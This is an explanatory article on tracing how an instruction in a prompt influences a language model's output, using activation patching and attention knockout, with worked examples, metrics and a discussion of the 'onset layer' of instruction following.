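# Tracing how the content of an instruction reaches a language model's output: activation patching and attention knockout

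## What it means to trace a rule through a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text, the prompt, and predicts how it continues. Prompts often contain instructions, such as to answer in one word or to return only one field of a record. An output that complies with an instruction is weak evidence that the model followed it, because the model might have given the same answer without the instruction or might have used only one word of it. Tracing a rule means finding out which part of its text changed the output, and through what path in the network.

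Researchers trace a rule through a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, mainly with two interventions on its internal computation. *Activation patching* runs the model on one prompt while replacing chosen internal states with those from a run on another prompt. *Attention knockout* prevents chosen positions in the prompt from receiving information directly from other chosen positions.

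*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) uses a prompt short enough to follow by hand. It contains a two-line record ("glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange"), a sentence saying to return the value for the requested field, a line naming that field ("field: glyph"), and an instruction to answer in one word. The correct answer is "sigma". A second prompt is identical except that its field line reads "field: fruit", which makes the correct answer "orange". Two prompts that differ only in the rule and have different correct answers form a *minimal pair*. In a patching experiment, the experimenter alters the model's run on the *base prompt* by inserting states from its run on the *source prompt*. The *rule tokens* are the tokens at the positions of the instruction under study. Here the sentence about returning a value is the same in both prompts, so any difference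 between the two runs has to start at the word "glyph" or "fruit" in the field line.

### Inside the network

The model first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (36 of them in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model). Each token position keeps a vector of its own all the way up, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

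$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ from its feed-forward block, also called an MLP.

The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position $i$ without access to the vectors at other positions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, attention usually routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward blocks often transform features and retrieve facts.

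Attention consists of several *heads* that run in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, the head compares the query at $t$ with the key at each position $i$ up to $t$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$A_{ti} = \operatorname{softmax}_{i \le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} A_{ti}\, v_i .$$

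Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The keys help determine how much position $t$ attends to position $i$, and the head then copies the values. In the example, a head at the end of the prompt might have a query that matches the key at "glyph", and the value there would then carry some information about "glyph" to the end of the prompt.

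The condition $i \le t$ is the *causal mask*. The model sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero, so no token receives information from a later one. To predict the next token, the model converts the final vector at the last token of the prompt, the *answer position*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For the model to output "sigma", this vector has to yield a high score for "sigma".

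### Direct reads and relay tokens

Suppose we run the model on both prompts of the minimal pair and compare the residual streams position by position. Before the first layer, they differ only at the field word. Earlier positions stay identical in every layer because the causal mask prevents them from attending to that word. At each later position, the vector entering the first layer is the same in both runs, and so is the feed-forward function, so the runs can differ only through the attention term, which contains the field word's key and value. After one layer, the difference has reached the later positions whose heads attend to the field word, and in the next layer it can spread from any of these. After the last layer, the answer position differs between the runs only if a chain of attention reads, each in a higher layer than the last, leads to it from the field word.

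The shortest such chain is a single read, in which the answer position attends to the field word. Longer chains pass through the tokens in between, which in this prompt are the words of the closing request for a one-word answer. One of these might copy information from "glyph" in an early layer and act as a *relay token*, which the answer position might then read some layers later. The *direct effect* of a rule is the influence that travels straight from the rule tokens to the answer position, and the *total effect* is the influence that travels by all routes.

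*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result and checks the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The paper studies applications that fill slots in a prompt template, but a rule is also a span of text. The theorem sets an upper bound on how strongly a vector can respond to a small change in a span. The bound is a sum over the attention routes from the span to the vector, with each step scaled by its attention weight. If there is no route, the response is zero. On Qwen3-8B, the direct route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing a slot's content. That median comes from application inputs, and the share for a given rule may be very different.

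Softmax gives every visible position some weight, so in an ordinary run some route always exists. The hard part is telling which reads matter, and the attention weights alone don't show which ones do. Xu and colleagues prove that a head can put nearly all its weight on a token and pass nothing on, because its output matrices may cancel whatever it reads. A token that gets very little weight can still matter, because the key depends on the token's content, and a head that ignores "glyph" could attend strongly to "fruit" in the same position. They construct a head whose weight on a token is about two in a billion and whose output still flips when the token changes. That head is artificial, and none of the 11,746 used inputs in their Qwen3-8B data received so little weight.

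The argument assumes that only attention moves information between positions. This is false for hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that carry a running state from token to token. A token can erase what earlier tokens left in that state, even if no later position attends to that token. Attention knockout therefore doesn't block every path between positions in these models.

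### Why the order of rule and material matters

In the running example, the record comes before the rule, so the field word can attend to it. A head at "glyph" in the field line can attend to "glyph" in the record and copy "sigma". From some layer on, the rule token may therefore hold the answer as well as the field name, and the answer position would only have to copy it. This complicates patching because a state copied from the "fruit" prompt might carry either the request "fruit" or the result "orange". Since the two records are identical, the model's answer would be the same either way.

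When the rule comes before the record, the vector at the field word is the same in every layer whatever the record contains, because tokens cannot attend to later tokens. The answer position can still attend to the rule and the record separately and combine the information. Alternatively, the record's tokens can attend to the rule, so that "sigma" is marked as the requested value, and then pass this information to the answer position.

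Prompt order can strongly affect accuracy on multiple-choice reading tests. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) compared prompts that put the passage before the question and answer options with prompts that put it after them. Across 21 models with a causal mask, accuracy was on average 14.72 points higher with the passage first. In encoder-only models, which have no causal mask, the gap was 0.02 points. With the passage last, the causal models scored about as well as with no passage at all, even though the answer position could still attend to it. Ok and Lee attribute this to the options' vectors being computed before the passage appeared, which leaves the whole comparison to the final position. Blocking the options from attending to the passage in passage-first prompts cut accuracy from 69.26% to 42.46%. Copying the options' states from passage-first prompts into passage-last ones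 raised accuracy by 6.0 points, about two fifths of the gap. These results support the explanation well, but a good part of the deficit remains after the patch.

A question about an image is closer to a rule. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, found that a question placed before the image changed the states at the image tokens, which a question placed after it cannot do. Yet four of the five vision-language models they tested scored lower with the question first (0.270 against 0.351 for Qwen3-VL-8B on one benchmark). Blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last, but had no effect on accuracy when it came first. A question placed first therefore had about zero direct effect on accuracy, but its content could still reach the answer through the image tokens.

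A crude remedy is to repeat the whole prompt, so that each token in the second copy can attend to all of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, this improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none.

### Meaning, words, position and presence

When a rule changes a model's output, the cause may be the rule's meaning, its wording, its position in the prompt, or the mere presence of an instruction.

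In the running example, it is hard to tell whether the model uses the meaning of the instruction or only matches its words, because the string "glyph" occurs in both the field line and the record. A head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it would produce "sigma" without anything in the network representing "the requested field". Asking for "the symbol" or "the entry that is not a fruit" would make the same request without a matching string. If the model still answered "sigma", simple string matching could not explain it.

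A rule's position in the prompt also affects its influence on the output. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) models how influence spreads through stacked attention layers, leaving aside the tokens' content. Causal masking shifts influence towards early tokens, since every later position can attend to them and pass their information on. Residual connections, and position encodings that favour nearby tokens, shift it towards recent ones. The combined profile is often U-shaped, with tokens in the middle of the prompt having less influence than those at either end. The direction is less predictable for actual rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), moving a block of rules unchanged from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by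 8.7 for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

The presence of an instruction can evidently help a model even when the instruction doesn't describe the task. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) reports that models trained on a few examples often learned as fast from irrelevant or misleading templates as from instructive ones. The phenomenon persists in newer models. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that used no vocabulary from the task. With the best ones, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.24% over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.79% with a standard request to reason step by step. A 0.8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the unrelated prompts (42.74% compared with 43.84%). Because the search selected the best of many candidates, these results don't show that any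 unrelated sentence would help.

The minimal pair rules out some of these explanations because both prompts contain a rule in the same place and format. A change of answer between them is therefore *content influence*, a change caused by the rule's content. Moving an unchanged rule and comparing the outputs measures *positional influence*. Neither comparison separates the effect of the rule's meaning from that of its wording, which requires testing paraphrases of the rule.

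### What deleting the rule cannot show

Deleting a rule can leave the output unchanged even when the model used the rule, because the prompt may contain the same content twice and either copy can be enough on its own. Duplicates therefore undermine the usual inference, described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), that a token had no influence if removing it leaves the prediction's probability unchanged. Xu and colleagues tested this with planted duplicates and found that removal separated used from unused inputs with a score of 54.0 to 68.8, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Instructions often contain this kind of redundancy. In the running example, "field: glyph" may well be enough to produce "sigma" even after the sentence about returning a value is deleted.

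A positive result is ambiguous too. Deleting the field line removes its meaning and its words, leaves the prompt with one fewer instruction, and moves the closing line nearer to the record. It also cuts every route from the field line in every layer at once. A changed answer therefore doesn't show whether the answer position got the information directly from the field word or through a relay token, or in which layers.

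Activation patching and attention knockout both grew out of attempts to connect a model's behaviour with what happens inside it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, changed "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that", which raised the ratio of the predicted probability of "he" to that of "she" from about 0.14 to 13.1. To measure how much of such a shift passed through a single neuron or attention head, they kept the original text and gave only that component the value it takes under the edited text. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the idea to whole residual-stream states. They added noise to the subject of a factual sentence, restored one clean state at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the right answer recovered. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise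 lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Using a second real prompt instead of noise turns this method into patching on minimal pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for activation patching, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. Attention knockout comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who extended the causal mask by setting the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity for a window of layers. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They describe causal tracing as a test of where information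 is located and knockout as a test of where it propagates.

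## Choosing prompt pairs and a measure of the effect

Patching can only explain a difference in behaviour that the model shows. If the model answers "sigma" whichever field the prompt requests, a patch has no difference to transfer. The first step is therefore to run both prompts of every pair without intervention and check the answers.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, used prompts that gave the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. They included a model only if it answered at least 85% of the base prompts correctly, then dropped every item for which it got any of the related prompts wrong. This left 214 to 256 items for each combination of model and language. Because of this filtering, the results describe only the items the model gets right.

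A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model ignored the instruction. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) therefore scored both exact matches and whether the answer was of a valid type. When asked whether sparrows can fly, a model that answers "no" has followed the instruction but got the fact wrong, while one that answers "brown" hasn't followed the instruction. The type check doesn't help in the running example, because "orange" is a valid type of answer to either request.

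### Writing, aligning and splitting the pairs

Pola and Balasubramanian set three requirements for their pairs. The prompt must contain everything needed for the answer, so that knowledge stored in the model doesn't interfere. A small change to the instruction must change the answer, and the two instructions must line up token by token. Another of their tasks asks for either the first or the last letter of "moonlight", and the two prompts differ only in that one word.

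Alignment matters because patching copies states by position. If the tokenizer keeps "fruit" whole but splits "glyph" in two, every later token in the "glyph" prompt shifts one position, and a patch in the closing line overwrites the state of one word with that of another. Comparing total lengths can miss this because two mismatches can cancel. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026), which patches five-word sentence openings, requires the token boundaries of all five words to coincide. It also requires each answer to add exactly one token without changing how the tokenizer splits the opening. Filtering on the model's behaviour then reduced 320 pairs to 252.

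It also helps to use each prompt in a pair once as the base, and to vary which field comes first in the record. Otherwise a patch that only makes the model more likely to output what is on the first line, or the word "orange", could be mistaken for one that transfers the rule.

Another source prompt, whose record reads "fruit: lemon", can show whether a patched state carries the request or the finished answer. The state carried the request if patching it into the base run produces "orange", and the answer if it produces "lemon". This prompt can only supplement the minimal pair, because it differs from the base prompt in its record as well as its request.

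Thavarasa and Sukumar achieved the same kind of separation by swapping the two outcomes in their rule, so that it read "output cat, otherwise dog". With a number above 5, the condition is true under both versions but the answers differ. In Gemma-3-4B, copying the last token's state from the swapped prompt in layers 20 to 22 left the answer at "dog" every time. In layer 23, the same patch changed it to "cat" 99% of the time. The state carried the truth of the condition in the earlier layers and the answer word in the later ones. Changing only the number cannot show this, because the condition and the answer then change together. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses a similar method on multiple-choice questions, swapping either the letter of the correct answer or its content.

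An experimenter who picks the layer with the largest effect and reports that effect on the same items will overstate it. The items need to be split beforehand, with one part used to choose layers and thresholds and the other to compute the reported numbers. The organisers of a competition on locating mechanisms in language models fixed the second prompt for every training, validation and test item in advance (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Thavarasa and Sukumar also fixed their thresholds in advance. For Qwen3-8B in Tamil, their rule selected a layer that scored 0.57, below the cutoff of 0.6, and they counted this as a failure even though another layer passed.

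New test items should also use new words. Thavarasa and Sukumar also trained a direction in the residual stream to swap "dog" and "cat". It worked on all 32 held-out items with those answers, but at most 1.3% of the time on "fox" and "owl". A test set for the running example should therefore contain field names and values that were not used to choose the layers, and preferably a second template.

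### What the second prompt removes

A patch traces whatever differs between the two prompts and nothing else. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in the city of". Pairing it with a prompt that ends in "the country of" locates the states that determine which attribute the model recalls. Pairing a sentence about the Colosseum with one about the Louvre locates the handling of the landmark, and pairing it with its Italian translation locates the language. For a rule, the main options are these:

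| Second prompt | In the running example | Question a patch can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite rule | "field: fruit" | Which states carry what the rule requests? |
| Another task's rule | "count the fields" | Which states carry the choice of task? |
| Unrelated text of equal length and likelihood | A stretch of encyclopedia prose | What does an instruction add to other text in its place? |
| Filler token | One meaningless token in place of the instruction | Can an inserted state supply the instruction by itself? |
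| Noise on the embeddings | Random numbers added to the input vector for "glyph" | Which states can repair the damage? |
| No rule | The record and the closing line only | What does adding the instruction change in total? |

Pairing a prompt with one that states the opposite rule isolates the effect of the rule's content, but it misses heads that only detect that a field is requested. Such a head has much the same output in both runs, so patching it has little effect even if the model depends on it. Finding it requires a second comparison prompt that doesn't request the field.

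When the second prompt in a pair gives a different task's instruction, the wording usually changes throughout. Bigoulaeva and colleagues, for example, paired "Given an adjective, state its comparative form" with a request for the adjective's antonym, keeping the adjectives the same. Such instructions rarely line up token by token, so it is safer to patch at a position that both have, such as the final punctuation mark. Unrelated text can match an instruction more closely in length and in the probability the model assigns to it, as it does in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025). Matching the probability matters because a bizarre string could affect the model for reasons unrelated to the missing task.

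The most direct way to test whether a single state is enough is to patch it into a filler token. Bigoulaeva and colleagues placed a filler token before the query and replaced its state with the state from the end of an instruction. If the right answer becomes more likely, the state carries usable information about the task, though the model may not normally rely on it.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses deletion, comparing prompts with and without a negative instruction. It patches only at the position where the model chooses its answer. Both prompts have this position, so the patch goes in the right place even though the prompts differ in length. However, the states there still reflect the instruction's length, format and position as well as its content. The paper also checks that an unpatched run reproduces the original probability exactly, which is a simple way to catch faulty code.

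Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how much the choice of intervention matters. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only information about token positions. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection looks essential. Replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so the connection looks irrelevant. They conclude that the intervention partly defines the task. Similarly, an experiment that deletes a rule from the prompt includes the model's handling of the rule's position in the measured effect, while one that reverses the rule does not.

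Early studies often used noise because it doesn't require a second wording of the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping the key words for similar ones. When they patched feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise, and the clear peak around layer 16 nearly vanished when they swapped words instead.

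A second experiment suggests why. GPT-2 small continues "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", partly through heads that attend to the right name and copy it. On ordinary prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on that name. When a word was replaced to make "John" the right answer, they attended to "John" in the same way, but when noise was used instead, they split their attention between the names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that influence where they attend closed the whole gap in the model's scores after word replacement, but only about half of it under noise.

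Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on real text. They call the evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks word replacement gave the sharper peak. Their experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and only one direction of patching. They recommend replacement wherever an aligned alternative exists. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also uses real second prompts, so that the patched components take only values the model would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds two checks: repeating the patch on held-out families of prompts, and patching in unrelated states as a control.

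### Sufficiency and necessity

Suppose the second prompt contains no usable rule. Copying a state from the run with the rule into the run without it tests *sufficiency*, or whether that state is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Copying in the other direction, which they call noising, tests *necessity*, or whether the model still gives the answer without the state. They stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

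When a prompt duplicates content, such as by stating "field: glyph" twice, restoring either copy brings back "sigma", but a necessity test that patches one copy at a time misses both. When the model needs two things together, such as the sentence about returning a value and the name of the field, removing either breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that the effects of patching a component and of removing it depend on different quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions.

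Because the two directions can find different connections, running both helps show how those connections combine. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), connections that only the necessity test finds are jointly required, those that only the sufficiency test finds are redundant, and those that both find have additive effects. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some additive connections are misclassified.

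When the paired prompts give opposite rules, every patch removes one request and inserts another, so it is useful to record both answers. If "sigma" is no longer the most likely answer but "orange" doesn't replace it, the original state was necessary for "sigma", but the new state was not sufficient for "orange".

It is easy to read too much into a finding that a late-layer state is sufficient to restore the answer. A state in layer 30 already reflects everything the source run computed at that position in earlier layers, so restoring it can bring back the answer even if the model finished applying the rule much earlier.

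### Measuring the change

The model's score for a token, before it turns the scores into probabilities, is the token's *logit*, written $z$ here. Let $y_B$ and $y_S$ be the correct answers to the base and source prompts. The *logit difference* is

$$D = z(y_S) - z(y_B),$$

so a patch that favours the source answer raises $D$. *Restoration* expresses the movement as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

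$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{base}}}.$$

The *flip rate* over $N$ items counts the patched runs whose top answer $\hat{y}_n$ is the source answer, and the *reciprocal rank* depends on where the source answer stands among all tokens:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat{y}_n = y_S^{(n)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{RR} = \frac{1}{\operatorname{rank}(y_S)}.$$

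Here are invented logits for the running example, with a vocabulary of only three tokens:

| Run | "sigma" | "orange" | "glyph" | $D$ | Top answer | RR of "orange" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base ("field: glyph") | 10 | 6 | 7 | −4 | sigma | 1/3 |
| Source ("field: fruit") | 5 | 11 | 6 | +6 | orange | 1 |
| Base with patch | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7 | −1 | sigma | 1/2 |

The patch moved $D$ by 3 out of a possible 10, so $R = 0.3$, and the reciprocal rank rose by 1/6, but the top answer was still "sigma". If all 50 items in a test set looked like this one, the flip rate would be 0/50, and an experimenter who reported only flips would conclude that the patched state carried no relevant information. If a stronger patch made "orange" the top answer on 20 of them, the flip rate would be 0.4.

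Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this threshold effect and recommend continuous measures for exploration, especially the logit difference. Backup components make the problem worse because they can compensate for much of a lost contribution, about 70% in a finding that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The remaining 30% is still visible in the logits but may be too small to change an answer. Discrete measures are better for a final check, where one often wants to know whether the answer changes.

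Probability is continuous, but equal changes in $D$ can change it by different amounts. In the invented example, the patch raises the probability of "orange" from about 2% to 23%. Another patch that moved $D$ by a further 3, giving logits of 7, 9 and 7, would raise it to 79%. Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with replaced names, the original right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the altered run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Probability therefore missed one of two heads known to work against the right answer, while the logit difference detected both.

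The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch simply damages the model. Suppose a patch lowers "sigma" to 6 and "orange" to 5, while an unrelated word jumps to 12. $D$ is again −1 and restoration again 0.3, although "orange" is now less likely than before. Checking each answer's probability reveals the damage. Thavarasa and Sukumar compared just the two candidate answers, and counted a flip only if the two together held at least 30% of the probability. Under that condition, random vectors of matched size produced flips about 2% of the time.

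Bigoulaeva and colleagues relied mainly on reciprocal rank, because inserting a very large vector can raise every logit at once. That would inflate the logit of a single answer, though it cancels in the difference between two answers' logits. Reciprocal rank suits prompts with no natural wrong answer to subtract, such as a query after a filler token. However, it weights changes in rank very unevenly, since moving from second place to first adds 0.5 and moving from fiftieth to forty-ninth adds 0.0004.

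Each measure fails differently, so it is sensible to require that they agree. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of audio-language models, accepts an effect only if it stands out from matched random interventions in both probability and log-odds. When there are two answers, the log-odds are the same as the logit difference. The study reports the share of flipped answers only as a descriptive statistic.

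Items with very small gaps can also distort average restoration. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a patch moves $D$ by 3 on an item with a gap of 10, and by 0.3 on an item with a gap of 0.1. The average of the two ratios is 1.65, while the ratio of the averages is about 0.33. Miller and colleagues found in real data that averaging per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores, with a few prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) keeps only items with a positive gap, which prevents division by zero but not by a very small number. Taking the ratio of the averages and showing the spread across items is safer.

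All these measures are based on a single next token. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this too narrow for open-ended answers, since a model has to keep following an instruction throughout a long reply. They instead measure how closely an internal state aligns with a direction obtained by comparing prompts with and without the instruction. This score can detect an instruction's effect before any particular word depends on it, but it has the same drawback as deletion, because the direction may also reflect the instruction's length and format.

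## Patching the rule's tokens layer by layer

The simplest patching experiment on a rule replaces the states at the rule tokens in one layer and checks whether the answer changes. Repeating it for every layer gives a curve that shows how far up the network those tokens still matter. For the running example, the general recipe that Heimersheim and Nanda give comes to this:

1. Run the model on the source prompt ("field: fruit") and save the residual stream at the word "fruit" after every layer.
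2. Start a run on the base prompt ("field: glyph") and let it proceed normally through layer $\ell$.
3. Overwrite the vector at "glyph" with the one saved for "fruit" after the same layer, leaving all other positions alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run.
5. Record whether the answer is now "orange", and record the logit difference as well.
6. Repeat for every layer and every pair, then swap the roles of the two prompts.

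With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of patched positions, $B$ for the base run and $S$ for the source run, step 3 is

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\ell} = \begin{cases} x_i^{\ell}(S) & i \in \mathcal{M} \\ x_i^{\ell}(B) & i \notin \mathcal{M}. \end{cases}$$

For 100 pairs, both directions and a 36-layer model, this takes 7,200 patched runs, which is affordable when the answer is a single token.

Patching the rule token at one layer also determines its states in every layer above. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run as one in which a single value is replaced and everything after it is computed as usual. Because the two prompts are identical before the field word, the patched word has exactly the same states as in the source run from layer $\ell$ to the top. Later tokens attend to the states of "glyph" in the first $\ell$ layers and of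 "fruit" in the rest, so the sweep in effect swaps the word at different points in the run.

### What the curve has to look like

The architecture fixes both ends of this curve. A patch before the first layer replaces the word's input vector, which is the same as editing the prompt, so it flips every item the model gets right. A patch after the last layer does nothing, because no layer remains to carry information from the rule token to the answer position, where the model makes its prediction. A high start and a zero end are therefore useful for catching bugs, but the only findings are where the flip rate falls and how abruptly.

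The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* runs the sweep over every position in GPT-2 small, using the text "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex". When the source prompt has "Carroll" in place of "Hart", the effect moves from the surname to the last token mostly around layer 10, though some of it moves earlier or later. When the source prompt has "Sarah" in place of the first "Alex", the effect moves first to the neighbouring surname token, in layer 4, and then to the last token, around layers 5 and 6. Someone who patched only the first name would have seen the effect fade while the model was still using the information at the surname token.

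A fall in the effect of patching one position is easier to interpret alongside a rise at another. In their if-then task, Thavarasa and Sukumar also patched the number to which the rule applies. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, this flipped up to 83% of answers around layers 14 and 15, and none by layer 20. By then the last token carried the result of the comparison. The number is the rule's input and not part of the rule, but comparing the effects of patching the rule's own tokens and the last token, layer by layer, would show in the same way where the rule's content goes.

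### The onset layer in Llama models

Pola and Balasubramanian built three small datasets and applied the sweep to their instructions in three instruction-tuned Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. *Key-Value* is the running example. In *Quote Attribution*, Jack suggests going to the park and Ben suggests the river, and the prompt asks who wanted to go to one of the two places. *Letter Selection* asks for the first or last letter of a word. They also chained the tasks into two-hop versions, where the second step depends on the result of the first. One such prompt lists a colour (indigo) and an animal (camel) and asks for the first letter of the selected field's value, so changing "color" to "animal" changes the answer from "i" to "c".

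For each curve, they looked for the layer at which the flip rate drops, which they call the *onset* of instruction following. They fitted a step function with one break, choosing the break $k$ that minimises the squared distance from the mean on each side:

$$\min_{k}\; \sum_{\ell \le k} \left(F_\ell - \bar{F}_{\le k}\right)^2 + \sum_{\ell > k} \left(F_\ell - \bar{F}_{> k}\right)^2 .$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the flip rate for layer $\ell$, and each side of the break must contain at least two layers. The onset layer is the last layer before the break.

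In every task and model, the flip rate was high from the earliest layers up to the onset, then fell to near zero. The depth of the onset varied between tasks and models. The paper marks the onsets on its plots but doesn't list their layer numbers, so readers can compare them only by eye. In the two-hop versions, the onset came at about the same layer as in the single tasks. Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where the model has taken in the instruction and the layers above start to carry it out without going back to the keyword.

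A step fit returns a break whatever the curve looks like. These two invented curves for an eight-layer model have the same onset:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Onset | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.015 |
| Gradual | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 0.20 |

Only the abrupt curve supports talk of a boundary. We would expect the gradual curve if many heads read the keyword at many depths, and its "onset" is just the middle of a slope. Pola and Balasubramanian also compute the mean flip rate on each side of the onset, which helps distinguish the two curves (0.975 and 0.025 for the abrupt one, 0.8 and 0.2 for the gradual one). The remaining error, or the number of layers the flip rate takes to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, would show the difference more directly.

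Other definitions of a boundary can give different layers. Thavarasa and Sukumar put the start of the answer stage at the first layer where patching the last token from the swapped-rule prompt flipped at least 90% of answers. In Gemma-3-12B, that was layer 29 for Chinese prompts and layer 35 for Indonesian and Sinhala ones, although the result of the comparison transferred best at layer 27 in all six languages. They found a gradual transition between layer 27 and the start of the answer stage, which a single onset layer would not show.

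### What a late null leaves open

Suppose that patching "glyph" after layer 20 no longer changes the answer. This shows that the model no longer needs the original token to produce "sigma", but the model may still be using the rule, because the tokens after the keyword may hold a copy of the request that later layers use. In Key-Value, those tokens make up the closing line and the answer prompt. Pola and Balasubramanian patched only the last of these, so their results don't distinguish a request that has moved directly to the answer position from one that is still stored in a relay token.

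The null result at late layers doesn't show that later tokens have stopped receiving information from the keyword. By layer 20 they already carry information from "glyph", and the patch then replaces the keyword's activation with the one from "fruit". Some of the new information might still reach them, with the model answering "sigma" because the earlier information outweighs it. The flip rate would miss such a partial effect, but the logit difference would probably detect it.

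The onset also doesn't show whether the keyword passed on the request or the finished answer. In all three datasets the instruction follows the material, so the field word may already hold "sigma". If later tokens copy "sigma" from it, the onset marks the point where the model has already retrieved the answer, which is close to the opposite of the proposed reading. Using the source prompt with "fruit: lemon" in its record would distinguish these two possibilities.

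Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, used this kind of design at the last token. They collected 15 retrieval tasks, from answering questions about stories to completing code, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each source prompt could differ from the base prompt in both its request and its material. In Pythia-2.8B, on one of the story tasks, patching the last token at layers before 13 changed nothing. Patching around layers 15 and 16 made the model give a mixed answer, which answered the source prompt's question from the base prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. Patching after layer 27 mostly made it give the answer from the source story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, patching at some layer gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives the right answer.

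This is good evidence that a request can reach the last token before the model has looked up the answer, and it gives some support to the idea that the model reads the instruction first and executes it later. The effect also held when the source prompt put its question before the story and the base prompt put it after, so the patched state didn't depend on one layout. But Variengien and Winsor studied older models and patched a different position, so their result doesn't show what the keyword's state contains at the onset in Llama 3.

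### The weak effect at the last token

Pola and Balasubramanian also patched the last prompt token and reported the results for the 8B model. The flip rate was near zero before the onset and rose some layers after it, but it peaked lower than when they patched the keyword. They conclude that the last token holds a weaker, more compressed form of the instruction.

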